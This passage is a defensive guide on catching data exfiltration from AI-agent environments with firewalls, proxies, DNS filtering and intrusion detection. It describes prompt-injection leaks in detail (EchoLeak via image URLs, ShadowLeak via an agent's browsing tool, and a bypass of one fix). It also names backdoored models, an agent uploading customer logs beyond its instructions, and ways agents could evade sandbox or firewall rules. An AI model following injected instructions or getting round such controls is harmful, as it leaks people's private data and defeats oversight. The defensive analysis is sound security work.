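# Using firewalls and intrusion detection systems to catch data leaving an AI-enabled environment

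## What firewalls and intrusion detection systems see of an AI system's traffic

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of an environment. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems (IDSs) can help detect or stop it. Firewalls control which traffic may pass between networks, while IDSs examine traffic or the activity on a machine and raise an alert when something looks wrong. Security teams first used both against malware, outside attackers and dishonest insiders, and now have to use them around AI agents as well. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may run a command, read a file, query a database or send a request to a website. An AI-enabled environment consists of the computers, tools, data stores and network connections that the model or agent can use.

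An agent that handles customer support needs the customer files, the credentials for the systems that hold them, and a network connection. A machine with all three has the means to exfiltrate data even before an attack. The defender can restrict outbound traffic (traffic that starts inside the environment and goes to a system outside it, also called "egress") and monitor the traffic that must still be allowed through.

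### How an AI component comes to send data out

A compromised AI component is a model, agent, tool server or software package that acts against its owner's interest. An outsider often causes this, but not always, and how much a network monitor can detect depends heavily on the cause.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. If an agent reads a web page, an email or a support ticket that contains an instruction addressed to it, the model may follow that instruction as though the owner had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is probably the most difficult case for network monitoring, because the software is what the organisation installed, the credentials are valid, and the resulting request leaves through the tool that the agent always uses.

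A tampered package or tool tends to leave more traces in network traffic. Agents install software packages that strangers wrote, and they call tool servers, which are programs that offer actions such as searching a document store. Whoever alters one of these can run code with the agent's access to files and keys. That code can open its own connection without involving the model, often to a host that the agent has no reason to contact.

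The model itself can cause a leak. Someone may have planted a backdoor during training, or by altering the model afterwards, so that it behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. A model that nobody has tampered with can also go beyond its instructions. For example, an agent repairing a failing script might upload the error log, including customer names, to a public text-sharing site so that another tool can fetch it. This leak involves no attacker and no known bad address that a firewall could block.

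A thief with stolen credentials may log in to the agent's control panel and direct the agent from there, in which case the traffic comes from the agent's machine as usual. If the thief instead copies an API key (a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to a service) and uses it from a computer elsewhere, the customer records travel from the business application to the thief without crossing the defender's network. Only the application's access log records that transfer. The defender's firewall and IDS could have detected only the earlier theft of the key, which is itself an exfiltration, perhaps of a few dozen bytes.

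### Packets, connections and flow records

Computers send data across a network in packets, each with a header that gives its source and destination and usually a payload that holds a piece of the data. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes four layers that each wrap the data. The application layer produces the data, such as a web request. The transport layer packages it and adds port numbers, which identify the program at each end. The network layer adds the numerical IP addresses of the two machines, and the hardware layer puts the result on the cable. Most applications use a transport protocol called TCP, which opens a connection with a short exchange of packets, delivers the data reliably and then closes the connection. UDP, the common alternative, sends packets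 without first opening a connection.

A flow record summarises one connection: the addresses and ports, the start and end times, and the amount of data sent each way, without any of the content. For example, a record might show that machine 192.168.1.100, port 1030, connected to 192.0.2.71, port 443, from 14:02:07 to 14:02:09, sending 2,100 bytes and receiving 5,400. Routers can produce these records as a by-product of their normal work, so collecting them takes little extra work. Scarfone and Mell note that a single analysis device can handle flow data from many networks, but can capture and analyse the packets themselves for only a few. Besides lacking detail, flow data can arrive late, because routers often send it in batches, with intervals ranging from a minute or two to half an hour.

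### Firewalls and forward proxies

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), NIST's other guide in this area, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls the flow of traffic between networks or machines with differing security postures. Firewall rules work in both directions, although people usually picture a firewall keeping intruders out. When its job is to stop traffic from escaping, the "protected side", in the guide's terms, is the one that faces the outside world.

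The simplest kind of firewall is the packet filter, which checks the source address, destination address, protocol, direction and usually the ports of each packet against a ruleset. It can enforce little more than rules such as "these machines may reach that address on port 443". Because it doesn't track earlier packets or examine the payload, it can't distinguish a request for a software update from a stolen customer list if the headers of both fit the rule.

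A stateful firewall also keeps a table of open connections. When a machine inside tries to connect to a server outside, the firewall checks its ruleset and, if the connection is allowed, records both addresses, both ports and the state "initiated" in the table. Once the two ends finish their opening exchange, the state changes to "established" and the firewall lets through later packets that match the entry. It blocks any packet that appears to belong to a connection missing from the table. UDP has no formal opening or closing, so the firewall tracks only addresses and ports and deletes the entry after a fixed time. Tracking connections helps against outsiders who forge packets, but it does much less against exfiltration, because a compromised component inside the network can open a genuine connection, send data out and receive replies.

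Application firewalls go further and interpret the protocol in use. Scarfone and Hoffman give the example of a firewall that recognises instant messaging on a port meant for web traffic. They also explain that a firewall can block the "put" command in the File Transfer Protocol (FTP), which uploads a file to a server, while still allowing downloads. A defender against exfiltration would like to distinguish uploads from downloads everywhere, but a firewall can do this only for traffic it can read.

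A forward proxy is a server that outbound requests must pass through, and it can check, log or refuse them. The machine inside the network connects to the proxy, which opens a second connection to the destination and relays data between the two. The proxy can also require each user or program to identify itself first. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend that most organisations use proxies for web traffic, partly because proxies help to find internal machines that make inappropriate connections.

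Where the firewall runs also matters. An operating system's built-in firewall can restrict a single machine very precisely, but an intruder or agent with administrator rights on that machine can switch it off. A firewall on a separate device avoids this weakness, but traffic between virtual machines on the same physical computer never reaches it. Agents often run on virtual machines that share a computer in this way.

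### Names and encryption

Programs refer to servers by name, but packets need numerical addresses. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that connects the two, and a resolver is the server that looks up addresses for the machines in an environment. If the resolver looked up a name recently, it answers from memory. Otherwise, it queries other DNS servers on the internet, ending with one that answers for the domain, and returns the result. These queries mostly travel over UDP, and a stateful firewall admits an answer only if it earlier let out the matching query. The resolver's log lists the names that machines looked up, including names of hosts that the firewall then blocked. DNS also needs its own monitoring because queries are outbound traffic and can reach a server controlled by the domain's owner.

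Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic; HTTPS is an ordinary web request inside TLS. The current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), replaced the earlier text for the same version in July 2026. Its stated aim is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. The two ends begin with a handshake in which they agree on keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate, and then they encrypt what they send. A device between them can still see the addresses, ports, timing and sizes, and usually the host name, but not the page requested, the form submitted or the file attached. The defender's own monitor has the same limits unless the organisation has arranged for a proxy to decrypt the traffic.

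### Signatures, baselines and blocking

An IDS works from copies of traffic or records of activity, and has two main ways of detecting suspicious activity. One is to use signatures, which are rules that match known patterns. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an email with an attachment named "freepics.exe", which is characteristic of a known piece of malware, and point out that the rule fails if somebody renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures are quick, and an analyst can easily see why one fired, but they only find what somebody has already described. They can also express a policy. For example, it is useful to copy the firewall's rules into the IDS so that it raises an alert when traffic gets through that the firewall should have stopped.

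Anomaly detection measures how far traffic deviates from a baseline, a statistical description of normal traffic, such as web traffic taking up 13% of the bandwidth during working hours. The system builds this baseline over a training period of days or weeks. It can catch activity that nobody has seen before, but it also produces many false alarms. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job doesn't run during the training period, it sets off an alert the first time it does. Missing real exfiltration is a worse error. If exfiltration is already under way during training, it becomes part of the baseline. If the baseline updates continuously, a patient attacker can increase the volume slowly enough that the baseline rises with it. Both kinds of error are a bigger problem with a fleet of AI agents, because a new tool or kind of task can suddenly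 change what the agents do.

Most products combine the two methods and also check whether each connection obeys the rules of its protocol. None eliminates errors, and raising the sensitivity catches more real incidents but also flags more harmless ones. Scarfone and Mell report that systems working mainly from flows are good at detecting large, sudden or unusually patterned activity, but less accurate on small, slow attacks over common ports. A careful theft of data would look much like these slow attacks.

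A sensor that detects a transfer can't always stop it. A passive sensor receives only a copy of the traffic, from a switch port or a tap on the cable. It can try to break the connection by sending reset packets to both ends, but these often arrive too late and have no effect on UDP traffic. An inline sensor sits in the path like a firewall and can drop packets, which makes it an intrusion prevention system. The difference matters a great deal for small secrets, because an API key fits in one packet and has already left by the time a passive sensor raises an alert. But with inline blocking, every false alarm interrupts somebody's work, and an overloaded sensor slows or breaks the network. Most organisations that run flow-based systems block sparingly or not at all, according to the same guide.

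That guide dates from 2007 and its firewall counterpart, Scarfone and Hoffman's revision, from 2009. NIST has replaced neither. It issued a draft revision of Scarfone and Mell's guide in 2012 but never finished it and has since retired it, noting in July 2022 that the comments on the draft no longer applied to the relevant technologies or threats. NIST's *News & Updates* lists no successor to either guide between late July and early November 2026. The mechanisms they describe have lasted well, but their remarks on common practice are out of date. Scarfone and Hoffman wrote that most web servers used only port 80, the port for unencrypted requests, and a monitor then could read much that a monitor today cannot.

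### Following one request

In an illustrative organisation, 200 agents with access to customer files and API keys each make 2,000 outbound connections per working day, or 400,000 in total. They need four services outside the environment: a model API, which receives their text and returns the model's replies; a package mirror, which holds copies of public software packages; a code host, which stores the organisation's source code; and one business application, which manages customer accounts. Spread evenly over eight hours, the traffic comes to about fourteen connections a second. If the routers deliver flow records every half hour, each batch covers 25,000 connections.

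Scarfone and Hoffman observe that organisations usually have looser rules for outgoing connections than for incoming ones, because their staff use applications on millions of external hosts. These agents use only four services, so the rules for their outgoing connections can be stricter.

Suppose a support worker tells an AI agent to mark a refund as approved. The agent's program sends the conversation so far to the model API over an outbound connection, including any customer data the agent has read during the task. The reply contains a tool call, which is short structured text that names a tool and its arguments (update the record, customer 4417, refund approved). The tool's code turns this into a separate HTTPS request to the business application.

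The agents' machines in this organisation have no direct route to the internet, so the tool requests a connection to the application's host name on port 443 through the forward proxy. The proxy refuses any destination not on its allowlist, so it checks the name against that list before getting the address from the resolver. It then opens its own connection to the application through the firewall at the edge of the network. The firewall's rules allow the proxy to connect out on port 443, so the firewall records the connection in its state table. The tool and the application complete their TLS handshake through the proxy and exchange encrypted data. A passive IDS sensor between the agents and the proxy receives a copy of every packet that passes between them.

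| Device | What it records of this request | What its record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Time, host name, address returned, and the proxy as the machine that asked | Which agent was involved; whether a connection followed; how much data went |
| Forward proxy | Time, the agent's machine, host name and port, permitted or refused, bytes each way | The page and the contents, unless the proxy decrypts |
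| Firewall | Time, the proxy's address and port, the application's address and port, the rule applied | The agent's machine; usually the host name |
| IDS | Often nothing, since no rule matched; some products log every connection, with addresses, ports, times and bytes | The contents, because of encryption |

Both the resolver and the firewall record the proxy as the origin of the request. To trace a line in the firewall's log to a particular agent, an investigator has to match it with the proxy's log by time and destination. Scarfone and Hoffman advise synchronising the clocks of all such systems. At fourteen connections a second, nearly all of them to the same four services, a two-second difference between the two clocks leaves about 28 possible matches.

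Even with perfect clocks, the combined record does not show why the request was made or whether the data was meant to leave. The support worker's instruction, the documents the agent had read and the text of the tool call are on the agent's machine or with the model's provider, where model-level monitoring (checks on what a model reads, reasons, writes or asks its tools to do) can reach them. If the agent had read a ticket containing an injected instruction and attached another customer's file to a record that an outside party can open, the resolver would log the same entry as for a legitimate request, the firewall would apply the same rule and the proxy would permit the same host name. The outbound byte count might be 60,000 instead of 2,000, but that is the size of a scanned letter, and support agents attach files for good reasons every day.

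If a tampered package had instead tried to send the same file to an attacker's server, the proxy would have refused the connection, kept the file inside the environment, and logged a host name that none of the 200 agents needs. The log entry would show the defender the machine, time and destination, but not which package was responsible or what it was trying to send.

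## Mapping the routes by which data can leave

The proxy could stop the tampered package because the package had no other way out. Other routes bypass the proxy, and some start on machines that the organisation doesn't own. Before choosing controls, a defender needs to list each route by which data could leave, the sensor that can observe it, and the owner of the resulting logs.

A list of exit routes has to start with the agents, and the IT department may not know about all of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Agents usually list their tool servers in configuration files, so those files are a good place to begin. Some are in the user's folder and others are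 inside individual projects. The paper's detection program read only the files in the user's folder, so it missed any tool server listed only in a project.

### Routes that start inside the network

An agent usually runs its commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and connections they can use. If code in the sandbox requests an outside host through the proxy, the proxy logs the machine's address and the destination. If the code tries to bypass the proxy, the firewall can log the attempt, which makes the firewall's log a useful check on the inventory. In the illustrative organisation, only the proxy should connect out on the agents' behalf, so an outbound connection from any other address in the agents' network means the inventory is missing a route.

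Data sent through tool servers is harder to trace. An agent can start an MCP server on its own machine and exchange messages with it without using the network. A network sensor records only the connections that the tool server then opens, and these come from the same address as the agent's. If the tool server runs on a separate machine, the sensor records one connection from the agent to the server and another from the server to the outside, with nothing to link the two. When 200 agents share the server, only the server's log can show which of them caused the second connection, and only if the server records the caller with each request. If another company runs the server, the customer's sensors record only the connection from the agent to the server.

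Shared services cause a similar problem. A package mirror typically fetches a package from the public internet when somebody first requests it, so it often has wider access than the agents that use it. Ben Naim (2026), in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud*, points to shared stores such as wikis and search indexes. An agent may write customer records to a store that many more people can read, and somebody else can take them out later. An agent can also pass data to a second agent that has access to destinations the first can't reach. Ben Naim rates outbound network monitoring as unable to detect either. He works for ARMO, which sells a competing kind of monitoring, and his ratings are judgements, not test results. Still, he is right that a sensor at the edge of the network doesn't receive traffic that stays inside, so for shared stores the access log is the better record.

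DNS belongs in the inventory too, because a machine with no route to the internet can often still query the resolver. The resolver's log identifies the machine that sent each query, whereas the firewall can identify only the resolver.

The model API receives the agent's conversations by design, and the proxy can't read them without decryption. Canale and Soulis list several hosts that might receive them: the model maker's own API, a cloud platform that resells the model, an aggregator that offers hundreds of models at one address, or a relay under an arbitrary domain name. A single setting on the agent's machine often determines the host, so changing one line could send every conversation to a stranger's relay. A model that runs locally produces no outside traffic.

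If an agent answers people outside the organisation, data can also leave in its replies. The outside user opens the connection, so a stateful firewall treats the reply as part of an established connection and doesn't apply its rules for new outbound connections. The agents in the illustrative organisation answer only staff, so it doesn't have this route.

### EchoLeak: the user's browser makes the request

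A model can put a link or an image in its answer, and the program that displays the answer may contact the address of that link or image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the whole address a browser requests, and that websites commonly log it. Any private data in the address therefore leaves with the request. A link usually needs a click, but a browser loads images automatically. The request comes from an employee's laptop, which may be on a different network from the agents and the sensors that monitor them.

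The security start-up Aim Security demonstrated this route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email, files and chats, and named the flaw EchoLeak. An email from an outsider could cause Copilot to include confidential information in the address of an image. Copilot's web page let the browser load images only from approved hosts, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, according to Aim Security's own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The browser contacted that service, which forwarded the request to the outside address.

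A customer's proxy would have logged an employee's browser connecting to a Microsoft Teams host, which is routine in any company that uses Teams. If the proxy decrypted the traffic, it could also have recorded the full address, including the stolen data. It's less clear who could have logged the second request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says this request would have reached the outside server from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's own address. The customer's firewall could have recorded the outside destination only if the request came from the victim's address, but Ravia's description of the relay fits a request from Microsoft's servers. An IDS sensor between the agents and their proxy would have received none of this traffic, because it doesn't cover staff laptops.

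Nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). GCVE's public record *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which includes Microsoft's advisory data, also contains an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that lists no exploitation. Microsoft was probably in the best position to know, because it ran both Copilot and the relay. A customer without decrypted proxy logs would have had little to check.

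The fix also had to come from Microsoft. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the leak, and Microsoft's advisory data list the flaw as exclusive to a hosted service, so customers had no software of their own to patch. Aim reported the problem in January 2025. Goldman writes that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, then found further issues in May. Reddy and Gujral date the server-side fix to May and describe changes that strip some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and NIST rated it 7.5. Both scores reflect a serious loss of confidentiality, but only Microsoft's also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a slight loss of data integrity.

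Chat applications can create the same route without a browser loading the image. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any address that appears in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that the data can therefore leave as soon as an agent posts its answer, before anybody clicks the link. If the chat company's servers fetch the address, the customer's sensors don't detect the request. Willison notes that an application posting to Slack can switch the previews off.

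### ShadowLeak: the request leaves from the provider's cloud

With EchoLeak, the customer's network carried the first request. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack in which that network carried neither the private data sent to the agent nor the request that leaked it. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes reports. Users can connect it to Gmail and other stores of private data. In Radware's demonstration, an email containing hidden instructions caused the agent to request an outside URL that included an employee's name and home address. The final version of the email worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

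The agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers. The mailbox data went from Google to OpenAI, and the stolen details went from there to the outside server. The customer's network carried only the user's question and the finished report. Radware points out that web gateways (proxies with added security checks), monitoring software on laptops and browser policies all miss such a leak. Adding sensors anywhere inside the customer's network wouldn't have caught the leak either.

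OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which a user's browser could load images in a ChatGPT answer, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that the agent's own browsing tool could open. The image restriction covered the kind of route used in EchoLeak but did not stop data from leaving through the browsing tool. That is a good reason to list the two routes separately, even when the same assistant creates both.

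ShadowLeak was a demonstration too, as far as anyone has reported. A Radware spokesperson told The Record that the company had not seen anybody exploit it (*OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*). This is fairly weak support, because Radware's researchers also say that the leak leaves a business customer with no network-level evidence. OpenAI's logs could settle the question, but the OpenAI statement quoted in the article doesn't address past exploitation.

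Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as provided, with nothing added, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware later found a way around this restriction, and OpenAI patched the bypass in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

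OpenAI has since described a broader check, called Safe Url, in *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. It looks for requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. It also covers Deep Research. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's account, ChatGPT accepts addresses that OpenAI's web crawler has already encountered and treats newly constructed ones as unsafe. The researcher thinks attacks are now harder but the problem remains unsolved. Customers can't observe this check from their own network, but they can decide which mailboxes and document stores to connect.

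### Telling 200 agents apart

Even when a sensor captures the traffic, the defender has to work out which agent sent it. The proxy in the illustrative organisation logs the machine each connection came from, which is enough if every agent has its own machine. If the organisation moved all 200 agents to a shared cluster that replaced their internal addresses with a single address, the proxy would log 400,000 connections a day from that address, and the source address would no longer identify the agent.

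The packets that reach the proxy no longer contain anything that identifies the agent. The cluster keeps a temporary table so that it can return each reply to the right agent, but unless it saves that table with accurate times, nobody can later work out which agent made a connection. If a suspicious connection appears, any of the 200 agents could be responsible, and the defender may have to suspend all of them to stop one. Unusual behaviour is also harder to notice, because an agent that doubles its traffic from 2,000 connections a day to 4,000 raises the total by only 0.5%.

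Giving each agent its own address solves this for every sensor that sees the traffic before a device rewrites the addresses. It works even with flow records, which contain little besides addresses. But clusters often create machines for a single task and then reuse their addresses, so the defender also needs a record of which agent held each address and when.

Separate proxy credentials identify agents even when they share an address. Each agent presents its own credential to the proxy, which logs the agent's name with the destination. The firewall and the IDS still can't tell the agents apart on their own, but an analyst can match their records to the proxy's. However, any program that can read a credential can use it. If a tampered package on an agent's machine used that agent's credential, the proxy would log the traffic under the agent's name. If one agent stole another's credential,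 the proxy would log the thief's traffic under the other agent's name.

If each agent has its own account with the business application and its own API key for the model, those services, like the proxy, can log the agent's identity. This helps most with a shared tool server, provided the server makes each onward request with the calling agent's account instead of one shared account. Separate identities also allow separate limits. Ben Naim gives the example of a sales agent that emails fifty prospects a day and a support agent that emails three escalations. A single limit for both would either interrupt the sales agent or let the support agent send far more than it should.

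None of these methods shows which program on a machine opened a connection. The operating system has that information, and monitoring software can record the program, the program that started it, the destination and the time. An investigator could then distinguish the agent from a tool server or an installation script that it launched. A software library is harder to identify because it runs inside the program that loaded it, so the record shows only that program.

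Canale and Soulis tested a related method on a Windows workstation. Their program looked for unapproved agents by matching running programs to the AI services they contacted. They ran it five times on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. It detected every agent in most of the runs, and it didn't flag any of the harmless programs that behaved like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simpler rules, based only on the pattern of processes and connections, flagged all of these lookalikes. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors.

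The timing results are more useful for attribution. Many AI services use content delivery networks, which serve unrelated websites from the same addresses. To identify the service, the program relied on names that Windows had recently looked up, which Windows kept for only one to five minutes. A single scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that worked intermittently. Software that records each connection as it opens avoids much of this problem. It should also send its records to another machine immediately, because a compromised component with administrator rights could delete them.

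### The inventory for the illustrative organisation

Suppose the organisation gives each agent its own virtual machine and proxy credential, and records which program opens each connection. The agents share a document-search server, and support workers read the agents' answers in a browser. A few employees have connected a hosted research assistant to their mailboxes.

| Route | Sensor or record | Owner of the logs | Remaining blind spot |
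|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection from the sandbox | Proxy, IDS on the agents' side, host records | The organisation | Encrypted contents; which library inside a program was responsible |
| Tool server on the agent's machine | Host records, and the proxy for onward connections | The organisation | Messages between the agent and the tool |
| Shared document-search server | The server's own log, and the proxy | The organisation | Which agent caused an onward request, unless the server logs the caller |
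| Package mirror | Proxy for the connection; the mirror's log for the request | The organisation; the mirror's operator | What the mirror requests from other hosts |
| Code host and business application | Proxy; the service's access log | The organisation; the service's operator | Whether the upload was legitimate |
| Internal stores and other agents | The store's access log, host records | The organisation | Anything a person copies out later by another route |
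| DNS | Resolver | The organisation | Which program asked, unless host records include DNS queries |
| Model API | Proxy for host, time and size; the provider's log for the account | The organisation; the model's provider | The text of the request, unless the organisation keeps its own copy |
| Browser or chat application showing an answer | Staff proxy and laptop records | The organisation; the operator of any relay or preview service | The full address without decryption; requests made by the relay or preview service |
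| Hosted research assistant | None on the organisation's network | The AI provider; the mailbox provider | Every request the assistant sends to an outside host |

The organisation can't add its own sensor for the last row. Before it connects any mailboxes, it should ask whether the provider logs the assistant's outbound requests, how long the provider keeps those logs, and whether a customer can obtain them during an investigation. If the answers are unsatisfactory, it can keep sensitive mailboxes disconnected.

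## Blocking outbound traffic by default and allowing named destinations

For routes that start on its own network, the organisation can block all outbound traffic except to the destinations that the agents need, an approach called default deny. The alternative, blocking only known bad destinations, lets data go to any server that nobody has reported yet. *Prevent data exfiltration*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, says teams often leave outbound traffic open because they don't want to break applications and because the risk feels less immediate than an intruder getting in.

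### From an open network to an enforced allowlist

The first step is to set the firewall at the edge of the agents' network to refuse every outbound connection, with one exception for the forward proxy. The rule has to cover both TCP and UDP, and both IPv4 and IPv6 (the older and newer addressing schemes), because a program could otherwise get around it by switching protocol.

Next, the organisation configures the agents and their tools to send requests through the proxy. Programs that don't support a proxy will stop working, and it is better to find them now than after the agents start serving customers.

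On AWS, DNS needs separate controls because queries to the built-in resolver don't pass through the network firewall. AWS offers a filter at the resolver, which can refuse queries for any domain that isn't on a list. A program could also query another resolver directly, so the firewall must block those queries. Because the illustrative organisation's proxy handles outside names, the agents' machines need the resolver only for internal ones. However, some tools look up a name before contacting the proxy, and they would fail if the resolver refused the query.

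The proxy then runs in audit mode, where it logs the requests it would have refused but still forwards them. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes this for an invoice agent on Microsoft Foundry, a service that hosts agents. The agent needs a finance API and a vendor API, so its policy lists those two host names, denies everything else by default, and starts in audit mode. Microsoft released the feature as a preview in September 2026 and says it isn't meant for production.

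Audit mode offers no protection because it logs the transfer of a stolen file without blocking it. Imam therefore has readers use a test environment, and the organisation should fill its own with invented customer records. The test also has to include rare tasks. A month-end report that never runs during the audit will fail the first time it runs under enforcement, much as Scarfone and Mell's anomaly detector misclassified a monthly transfer.

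When building the allowlist, it is safer to write down what each task needs, compare this with the audit log, and add an unexpected destination only when somebody can name the task that requires it. If every destination were copied from the log, and a tampered package had contacted its owner's server during the audit, that server would go on the list too. Imam recommends exact host names, so that a reviewer can understand the list without working out what a wildcard covers.

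When the organisation turns on enforcement, it should test one connection that ought to succeed and one that ought to fail. It should also check the product's defaults. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes, blocks unlisted hosts by default, but its rules for individual web requests start in audit mode. If an administrator writes a read-only rule and leaves it in audit mode, the agent can still write and delete.

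The last step, review, is ongoing. Each entry needs an owner, a reason and a date for the next check, and the proxy's log shows which entries are no longer used. Temporary exceptions need particular attention. OpenShell lets a human operator approve a new destination when an agent first asks for it, and the approval lasts until somebody destroys the sandbox, so a sandbox that runs for six months could collect dozens of approvals.

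AWS suggests a different order for existing systems, starting with DNS filtering and threat detection and then adding the network firewall. That makes sense for an organisation with hundreds of old applications whose destinations nobody has written down. A new group of agents has no existing traffic to disrupt, so it can start with all outbound traffic blocked by default.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

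An agent that can run commands can edit files, change settings and start other programs, so any rule that depends on its cooperation is weak. Imam's example is a destination check inside the code that an agent normally uses for web requests. The check works only when a request goes through that code, and a newly installed library may send requests through its own code instead.

Proxy settings have the same weakness. Most programs read them from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to them, and a program can ignore it. OpenShell addresses this by removing the direct route to the network. Under Docker and Podman, two common systems for running isolated programs, it disables networking for the agent's container and leaves only a private channel to the trusted process that checks each request. It gives a virtual machine no network device. On Kubernetes, which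 runs containers across many machines, OpenShell relies on network policies, which work only if the operator has installed a network plug-in that enforces them.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on coding tasks, has a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub, the firewall covers programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not MCP servers, programs that run during the configured setup steps, or anything outside GitHub's own task-running environment. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it isn't a comprehensive solution. An organisation that gives Copilot access to an MCP server holding customer data therefore needs another barrier around that server.

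It also matters who can change the allowlist. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation's administrators could set the list centrally and stop individual repositories from adding entries. By default, however, the list is still controlled separately in each repository. GitLab, which also hosts code and runs agents on it, reads a project's network rules only from the project's main branch, so an agent's edit has no effect until somebody merges it. This offers no protection if the agent can approve its own merge.

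If a GitLab job's sandbox can't start, the job runs without one by default, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log, according to GitLab's guide to checking its sandbox rules. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such a job fail instead. The setting may not work when a project supplies its own container image, because it depends on finding the sandbox program inside the image. A firewall outside the job would still apply if the job ran without a sandbox.

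Agents that can create cloud networks also need to be prevented from creating one without a firewall. AWS describes organisation-wide policies that forbid this, whatever permissions the account has.

### Refused connections as alerts

Under default deny, a refused connection has only a few possible explanations. The allowlist may lack a destination that a task needs, a harmless program may be trying to contact its developer's servers, or a component may be doing something it shouldn't. Each of these requires someone to act, which isn't true of most intrusion alerts.

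Suppose that, a month after enforcement begins, the 200 agents make 400,000 connections a day and 30 are refused, 25 of them from a single library that reports usage statistics. The organisation can turn that reporting off, leaving five refusals a day, few enough for an analyst to investigate. A detector that flagged 0.1% of the permitted connections would produce 400 alerts a day, most of them probably harmless.

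The defender also gets the alert before losing the data. To open a connection through the proxy, a program first sends the destination's host name and port, and the proxy can refuse before the program sends anything else. The illustrative organisation's proxy checks the name before looking it up, which also prevents a leak through the lookup itself.

An alert's usefulness depends on what it contains and who receives it. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data*, a promotional page, says OpenShell logs the destination, port, program and reason for each refusal. An attempt that uses a permitted destination produces no refusal, so this is not the complete record of exfiltration attempts that the page claims. GitHub's firewall adds a warning to the pull request (the page where a developer reviews the agent's proposed changes), with the blocked address and the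 command responsible. That is good evidence, but the security team should also get a copy, because the developer wants the task finished and may be able to unblock the address by adding it to the allowlist.

An ordinary program that can't connect usually reports an error and stops, but an agent may try something else. If the firewall blocks an agent from reaching a text-sharing site and the agent then uploads an unusually large file to the permitted code host, the blocked attempt makes the upload worth examining.

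### Filtering by address, host name, path or program

Filtering by IP address needs only a basic firewall, but it works badly for large public services. Microsoft warns that GitHub and public package registries such as PyPI and npm use large, frequently changing ranges of addresses, and that an out-of-date list breaks the agent. Microsoft's hosting platform has a bypass that lets an agent reach these services through the platform's own connection while the customer updates its firewall, but that traffic doesn't go through the customer's firewall or appear in its log. Filtering by address works better for a service with a fixed address.

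Host names change less often than IP addresses, and people can read them, but products differ in what an entry covers. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain also permits all its subdomains. This is convenient when the domain is the company's own, but dangerous when it belongs to a hosting platform that gives a subdomain to anyone who signs up.

A rule can also restrict the URL path, the part of the address after the host name. Copilot's firewall can permit one project's folder on a package server and block the folder next to it. OpenShell can also restrict a web request's method, which indicates the kind of action. GET normally retrieves something and POST normally submits something, so permitting only GET helps block uploads. However, a GET request can still carry private data in its address, as EchoLeak's did, and some harmless reading uses POST. Git, the program that copies source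 code to and from a code host, sends a POST request even when it downloads, so the rule has to use the path to separate downloads from uploads. For encrypted traffic, path and method rules require a proxy that decrypts it.

OpenShell can also tie each destination to a calling program. In an example policy from NVIDIA, the Git tools can reach GitHub and the Python package installers can reach PyPI, but the agent's own program can reach neither. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each program the first time it runs and refuses the connection if the file later changes. This would stop a tampered package from contacting the code host directly, but an agent could still run Git and push files to a stranger's repository, because the policy permits both Git and GitHub. A rule can also permit everything a named program launches, which makes the restriction nearly meaningless if that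 program is a general command shell.

The illustrative organisation should allow destinations by host name and add program and path rules for those that accept uploads. The extra rules take work to maintain and add little protection for a package mirror that offers only downloads.

### A live connection or a cached copy

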